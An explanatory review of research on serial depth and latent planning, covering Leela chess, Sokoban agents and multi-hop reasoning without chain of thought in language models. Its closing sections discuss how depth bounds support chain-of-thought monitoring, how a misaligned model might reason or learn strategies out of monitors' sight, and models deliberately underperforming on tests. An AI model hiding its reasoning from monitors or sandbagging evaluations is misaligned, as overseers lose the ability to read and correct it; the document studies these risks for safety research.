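Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked which move Leela would choose if it stopped partway. They skipped the contributions of the remaining layers and sent the activations straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. Then they had the resulting players compete in a tournament. They number the layers from 0 to 14.

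| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 60 percent of the total gain, but this measure may understate what earlier layers compute. The output stage was trained on the final layer's activations, so it may miss results that earlier layers represent in another form. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square was most important around layers 10 and 11, where play in this table is still at the level of a weak beginner.

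The network's top-ranked move often changes from layer to layer, sometimes from the correct move to a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the full network doesn't. The correct move in these puzzles is usually a check or a capture, but in about two-thirds of them the network plays a quiet move instead. Eighty-seven percent of the puzzles involve a sacrifice.

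An early layer could pick such a move by luck, since early layers favor captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. They also looked at the forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 30 percent of these. Look-ahead was therefore decisive in a sizable minority of these cases, and the move had other support in the rest.

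They attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which the last layers apply. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. But with the same shift, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the benefit may come from making the network play more aggressively on a test that rewards aggression.

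Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average, so the search does not explain the network's errors. In 97 percent of cases, the network's own value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Miłosz and colleagues had seen this pattern in five of six positions, and Sandmann and colleagues found it across thousands. Enumerating the legal moves and comparing the network's value estimates after each one would therefore correct most of these errors.

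*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, a queen capture gives immediate checkmate, but the network assigns it a probability of only 29 percent, compared with 36 percent for a pawn capture. The researchers trace this failure to features that exaggerate how much White's defense depends on a particular pawn.

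Both studies fit a version of the mixture view in which look-ahead is one influence on the choice and general heuristics can outweigh it. The roles are less clearly divided than in a system where a policy proposes candidates and a search decides among them.

### Sokoban agents with time to think

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agents in the studies below learned from reward alone, with no search program to imitate, and they keep their activations from one time step to the next. They use a design called DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each action, making nine layers in sequence. Because the activations carry over, a plan can develop over far more than nine layers.

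Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict two things about every square on the board: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes with only 160 weights, given just the activations at that square, did much better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form trails that mostly lead from boxes to targets.

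Bush and colleagues then changed these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. When the researchers added the probes' vectors to its activations to favor the long route, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent, depending on the layer. Vectors from random probes worked in at most 34 percent of levels.

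Harder levels show why such interventions are necessary. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that one probe could predict at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing the activations that this probe reads redirected the agent about half the time. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but changing the activations it reads altered the agent's action only 7 percent of the time, so the network mostly didn't use the information this probe detected.

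Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each game because the plan was still forming. By the sixth step, the agent has run 54 layers, so the 50-step predictions don't show that nine layers can produce a 50-step plan.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), shows how the plan forms. For each direction, certain activations represent that a box on a given square will move that way. The network first activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a path turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares, so that another path can replace it.

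This method uses both width and depth. It extends the paths for all the boxes at once. It also builds each path from both ends, which halves the number of rounds, so a 20-square route needs about ten. Longer routes still need more rounds.

As expected, giving the agent extra time to compute helps. Bush and colleagues made an agent wait for five steps before moving, which added 45 layers of computation, and the plan decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, with the largest gains on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

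The agent also learned to walk in circles to gain time to plan, even though every step carries a small penalty. It tends to do this at the start of a level, when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during the circles than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

This is some of the clearest evidence that serial depth limits a trained network, because waiting gives the agent more computation but no new information about the level. The gain is modest because the agent already solves most levels that aren't especially hard. The gain held steady on hard levels but shrank slowly on medium levels later in training. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learned better heuristics for when to think.

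Plans can also form in a network that doesn't reuse its layers. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study both report evidence of plans in a ResNet (an ordinary stack of convolutional layers) trained on the same game.

### Look-ahead or a remembered continuation

A network can represent a future move without comparing it with alternatives. If Leela was trained on thousands of positions where a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook checkmate on h4, it might learn to recognize the whole pattern and activate both squares together. A probe would then find the third move, the checkmate, and patching h4 would weaken the first move by damaging part of the pattern, even though the network never computed the position after the sacrifice.

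Leela's training makes this a serious possibility. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so its training targets reflected what happens several moves later. Those targets included only the current move and the game's result, so training didn't directly require the network to represent the continuation. But memorizing how a pattern usually continues could help it predict both.

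The general-purpose heads are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the network stores each continuation separately. But the network could still be using a more flexible heuristic that links a capture on one square with a follow-up on another. Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether a network represents several candidate lines at once. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles where Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each. Replacing the vector on the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Both lines were therefore active in the same forward pass. This doesn't show that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 percent, so lowering the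 probability of one likely move automatically raises that of the other.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also reports that different candidate moves have largely parallel pathways through the network, which is expected because the output stage scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. These pathways could amount to evaluating first moves in parallel, with little or no branching into later moves.

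Taufeeque and colleagues found that when two path segments conflict in the Sokoban agent, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. But the 2024 study found no sign that the agent represents several complete plans at the same time or estimates how good each plan is, and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't use explicit search. The strength of a path's activation may serve as a crude evaluation, but it would apply to segments, not to whole plans.

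Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found the network's estimate of how good a line's final position is, raised or lowered it without changing the moves themselves, and saw the first move change. If the network merely remembers the continuation, it should have no such separate estimate. Jenner's experiment with the piece-movement heads comes closest to this test, because it left the third move in place and blocked only information about its consequences. The large drop in the log odds suggests that the network uses something about what the third move achieves, though the experiment didn't isolate an estimate of its value.

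Researchers could also test for look-ahead by changing the goal. They could keep the chess pieces and their moves, change how a player wins, and include the change in the network's input. A network with a reusable look-ahead routine should adapt to the new goal with little retraining, whereas one that relies on remembered continuations would keep playing toward checkmate. Cruz leaves even slightly modified rules to future work.

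Sokoban agents have passed an easier form of this test. The targets are part of the input, and the same weights extend paths from wherever the targets are. Bush and colleagues show examples of an agent planning in levels with additional boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear or vanish during play. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage with one that accepts boards of any size, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. An agent could hardly solve those levels by looking up remembered solutions, although the goal was still to push boxes onto targets.

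The same agent failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16×16, no matter how long it waited, so running more layers doesn't guarantee longer plans. In the later study, multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the agent keep longer paths stable, and it solved a 40×40 level.

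## How much language models do without written reasoning

A Sokoban agent gets more time to compute by waiting before it moves, and a language model gets more by writing out its reasoning. Making the model answer immediately removes that extra time, which allows a rough test of the argument about depth. If models get better at answering without a chain of thought while their serial depth hardly grows, something other than depth must be responsible. If they improve mainly when depth increases, a lack of depth was probably limiting them.

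Many tasks are not useful for this test because chain of thought barely changes how well models do on them. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and finds large benefits mainly in math and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well without written reasoning unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Those models are now old and exam questions are short, so this is weak evidence about long plans. Tests in which each step depends on the result of the previous one are more informative.

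### How fast depth has grown

Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters therefore tends to be only twice as deep. A common rule for efficient training says that active parameters should grow with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with its eighth root. Training computation for frontier models has increased about fivefold a year, which implies yearly growth in depth by a factor of

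5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

At this rate, depth doubles every three to four years. Developers have added serial computation mostly by having models write more.

No open model that reasons in written text scores above 17,000 on the measure used by Sheffield and colleagues, who would be surprised if any closed model scored more than twice that. Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, except for the recent Kimi-K3, which uses a type of attention with more steps that must run in sequence.

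Outsiders have to rely on company disclosures for the depth of closed models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki's statement that the depth of all OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, and depth growing 22 percent a year would double in that time, so the statement is consistent with the trend in open models.

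But a factor of two is still an increase, and it may have come all at once. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

### Questions that take several lookups

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model has to recall the age before it can look up the element, so the question takes two dependent lookups, or hops. A 3-hop question might require recalling someone's age at death, then which US state was that number to join the union, then that state's flower.

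The model had to give the answer immediately, and responses that began with anything else were marked wrong. Greenblatt chose facts that rarely appear together and wrote the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. In some tests he added filler tokens after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer.

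| Model | 2-hop | 2-hop with filler | 3-hop | 3-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the 2-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the 3-hop questions, so models have improved a great deal since 2023. The improvement hasn't been steady, though, because Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

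The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it by supplying the beginning of the model's answer, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a slightly less than 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

No model did much better than chance on 4-hop questions. If a fourth lookup had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, Gemini would still have answered about 19 percent of them correctly. The limited-depth view predicts a sudden drop like this, although the 4-hop questions also combine different facts from the 3-hop questions.

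A second experiment shows how much one extra dependent step can lower accuracy. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he proposed asking them for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro now get this right every time. In Greenblatt's larger set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent with the question repeated five times, and Gemini scored 89.0 percent with filler.

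He then asked for the *name* of the element whose atomic number equals the sum. The scores fell to 7.3 percent for Opus 4.5 and 36.0 percent for Gemini. The two sets of questions differ slightly, since the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts. But gaps in Opus 4.5's knowledge can't explain such a large drop, because it answered 99.7 percent of individual lookups correctly in the main study, and 96.8 percent of the multi-hop questions when it could write out its reasoning.

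When Greenblatt asked for the sum of several independent facts, models did a decent amount better than on questions with the same number of lookups where each depended on the last, though the difference was smaller than he had expected. Some of their wrong answers were also close. With six facts to add, Gemini came within 10 of the correct total 75 percent of the time, even though a typical total was near 300. A learned estimate can be useful for a sum, but not for naming a chemical element, where an atomic number that is off by one gives the wrong name.

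### Long calculations and the jump with Astra

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) measured how long a calculation OpenAI's models can do without writing anything down. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables, followed by a random series of updates, such as setting b to b − d and then d to a + 1. The model reads the whole series and returns only the final value of one variable. The series that Astra got right half the time were about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those of GPT-4.

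Astra guessed some answers from statistical regularities instead of doing every step. For example, multiplication and division make some results much more common than others. Baert wrote one version of the task that uses only swaps and another that uses only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, so that any value could come up. Every model did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled chains about three times as long as the others did.

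These figures come from one person's informal test. Sol's chains were about 1.75 times as long as GPT-4's (seven versus four), after roughly three years of progress in other respects. If Sheffield and colleagues are right that depth changed little over those years and then rose with Astra, ability on this task improved slowly until depth increased and quickly afterward, which favors the limited-depth view.

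Doubling the depth could account for the whole jump. A network that carries out the updates one after another can follow chains twice as long when it has twice as many layers. The gain can be larger if the network uses a parallel shortcut that combines neighboring updates in pairs, because the possible length then doubles with every round of combining. Swaps can be combined this way, so removing the statistical regularities doesn't guarantee that a model works through the chain in order.

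Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, also finds that Astra is much better than Sol at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. On a selection of problems that Sol does badly on, Astra does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Because the problems were selected, these results don't show how often Astra succeeds in general, but they do show that its multi-hop reasoning without a chain of thought is still limited.

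### Where the improvement comes from

Greenblatt's results are harder to attribute to depth. They show a large improvement from GPT-4 to two models from 2025, but the companies that made these models haven't disclosed their depth. If depth followed the trend in open models, it grew by about half or a little more over that time, while accuracy on 2-hop questions rose from 9.7 to 60 percent. At least four other factors could explain the improvement.

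The simplest explanation is that models have stored more finished answers. A model asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death needs only one lookup if it has already read that the answer is radon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) excludes this possibility by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so no earlier text could have contained conclusions that depend on them. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. If a model learns that an invented character is married to a real singer and can then say where the character's spouse was born, it must have combined the two facts itself.

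Depth doesn't explain the failure with two invented facts, because the models had enough layers for two lookups. Models have usually seen a real fact many times in different contexts, which probably makes it easier to use in a longer chain. Greenblatt saw a similar effect with Opus 4, whose score rose from 31 to 52 percent when he restricted his 2-hop questions to better-known facts. But Gemini's score fell slightly, from 60 to 53 percent, and he has only a tentative explanation for the difference.

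Models may also have seen the test questions in training. This probably matters little for Baert's randomly generated calculations or Greenblatt's odd combinations of facts, but published benchmarks are more exposed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested this by changing the numbers in problems. Without written reasoning, models still gave the answer to the original problem in around 30 percent of cases. For the largest model, the share fell below 20 percent in most languages when it could write new reasoning. The paper concludes that models mostly recompute their answers. That may overstate the result, since a model that avoids the old answer hasn't necessarily found the new one, but pure memorization would produce the old answer in far more than 30 percent of cases.

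Parallel computation over extra tokens explains part of the improvement. Adding filler tokens raised Gemini's 3-hop score from 18 to 34 percent. These tokens give the model hundreds more positions at which to compute but no extra layers, so they add width and almost no depth. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests, so newer models have learned to use the extra width.

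One likely reason that width helps with steps that have to happen in order is that a transformer processes the first words of a question without access to the last ones. Filler, or a second copy of the question, adds positions that have access to the whole question. Greenblatt found that repeating the question worked about as well as filler, which fits this explanation. Extra positions could also give the model several chances to recall the same fact.

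Models may also make better use of each layer. Greenblatt put tables of all the facts Opus 4.5 might need in its input, so that it could look them up instead of recalling them. With repeats, it answered every 2-hop and 3-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the 4-hop questions. So the network has enough layers for four dependent lookups, at least when the facts are in its input.

Recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than copying one from a table. Another possibility is that the model stores a fact it needs in too early a layer. If it recalls Tesla's age in layer 40 but stores what it knows about the elements in layer 25, it has already passed the layer it needs. This is Vendrov's objection to reusable search routines, applied to facts. A network could avoid this problem by storing important facts in several layers, which takes more weights but no more depth.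 A looped transformer doesn't need the copies, because it runs layer 25 again on the next loop. Looping might therefore have helped Astra with multi-hop questions more than its total depth suggests.

Some models may also skip steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that a model can recall information relevant to a later hop early on, and that this shallow recall, which the paper compares to intuition, can influence its answer. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the experiments used relatively small models.

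These results support a modest version of the argument for heuristics. Better training and more effective use of width can replace some written reasoning, and they probably explain more of the 2-hop scores than extra layers do. But so far models have only gone from one or two dependent recalls to two or three, while models that write out their reasoning do thousands of dependent steps.

### Training a model to drop its written steps

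Developers can also try to move written reasoning into the forward pass deliberately. Deng, Choi and Shieber proposed an early method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). It starts with a model that writes out its steps and gradually takes them away:

1. The model learns to solve problems by writing out every intermediate result.
2. The researchers remove a written step from the training examples and train the model to reach the same answer without it.
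3. They remove another step and train again, and continue until only the answer is left.

Suppose a model writes down the result of each of the eight updates in a calculation. If training removes all eight results at once, the model must learn to do the entire calculation without them. If training removes them one at a time, the model only has to learn at each stage to do one more update without writing its result, starting from weights that already handle the rest. This resembles expert iteration, except that the model's written reasoning takes the place of the search program.

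A network with 60 layers that needs three layers for each step can do at most 20 steps without writing them down if it takes them one after another. It can handle many more if the steps have a parallel shortcut and training finds it. On an inherently serial problem, such as evaluating a large circuit of logic gates, the network would eventually run out of layers however slowly the researchers removed the written steps.

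In practice, training may fail well before that. Saparov and colleagues' small transformers often failed to learn graph search even with more than enough layers, and the models that had learned made-up facts couldn't combine two of them. Removing written steps gradually should make learning easier, but it can only work on types of problem that already have written solutions. A model that learns to do long multiplication without writing out the steps doesn't thereby learn to do the same when planning something no one has done before.

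### What a depth bound leaves open

A bound on opaque serial depth limits how much a model can work out between written tokens, but not what it has already learned to do. For example, the agent in the row of ten states heads for a reward ten moves away without planning the route.

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave training out of their measure. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust the weights, passes information from the end of the network back to the beginning without going through text, so counting it would give every model an enormous depth. The exclusion makes sense for a measure of what a model can reason about in use, but it omits the stage in which amortized search does its serial computation. A low bound is therefore good evidence that a model can't carry out a long, *novel* chain of reasoning without writing some of it down, but much weaker evidence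 that it can't follow a strategy it learned earlier.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, widens this gap. Suppose a system discovers an effective strategy by feeding its internal vectors back into itself for 1,000 rounds before it writes anything. A company then trains an ordinary 60-layer model on the system's answers. The new model's measured depth is still 60 layers, but it may learn to carry out the strategy in situations like those in its training data, even though it could never have worked the strategy out itself.

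Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that shallow models might acquire skills from deep ones that they couldn't have learned on their own, or couldn't have learned while people were monitoring their outputs. They worry most about skills that would make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. They suggest that companies disclose whether they distill from models with high opaque serial depth.

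A defender of depth bounds could reasonably reply that people had an earlier opportunity to notice the problem. Before a shallow model can use such a skill out of habit, some system has to produce the behavior and training has to reinforce it. If that system was also shallow, any long reasoning behind the behavior passed through text that people could have read. If it was deep, its developer knew this from the design.

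This reply is stronger for strategies that take a long chain of reasoning to discover than for those that training builds up in small pieces. When an agent learns values by trial and error, no system has to think through the whole plan, so there is no chain of thought to read, during training or afterward. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which describes plans, including deceptive ones. And a developer might reward a general skill for harmless reasons, such as anticipating what another party will do, and the model might then use it elsewhere.

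In each of these cases, the finished model's reasoning might contain no sign of the problem, so developers would have the large but not impossible job of examining the training data and what training rewarded. However, learned skills tend to become less reliable in less familiar situations, as the chess and Go results showed. A model trying to follow a learned strategy in unfamiliar conditions may therefore have to reason about what to do next. If the model is shallow, any long enough stretch of that reasoning has to appear in its text, where developers can read it.

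### Depth limits as a safeguard

Researchers disagree about how low a depth bound has to be to make monitoring reliable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes two very different views. Fabien Roger's definition of a model that reasons mainly in text allows up to 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a system could run about 250 passes in a row and still qualify. (He counts operations differently from Sheffield and colleagues, so their 17,000 isn't directly comparable.) Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking experts on circuit complexity about the argument, reports that a depth bound has to be *very* low to be of much use.

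The results on language models give some support to Irving's concern. Small differences in depth may matter a lot when a network has learned a parallel shortcut, and no one knows how many steps a dangerous plan would need. But the models Greenblatt tested couldn't reliably chain four unrelated facts, which is much simpler than developing and revising a complicated plan. He notes that a misaligned model would probably rely on facts that are much more closely associated than those in his questions, so the number of facts a model can chain doesn't directly measure its ability to scheme.

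A bound is also useful only if it stays in place. The same essay quotes Greenblatt's objection that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops is currently set low but could easily be raised by OpenAI. Baert also points out that in some looped designs, later tokens can reuse the results of earlier tokens' final loops, so hidden depth grows with the length of the text. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way, but a figure for depth per token wouldn't rule it out.

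Several safety researchers told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about what other companies might build next (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on the model, say Astra's chain of thought is already substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed.

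An alternative to calculating a model's depth is to measure what it can do without a chain of thought and treat that as the warning sign. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates the length of task that frontier models can complete without one. Sheffield and colleagues support such measurements but see two difficulties. First, a model may score badly because it doesn't try very hard when it has to answer at once, or because it is deliberately underperforming. Training it on the test tasks would reduce this problem but might also teach it new abilities. Second, developers can run these tests only on a model that already exists, whereas they can calculate its depth before deciding whether to train it.
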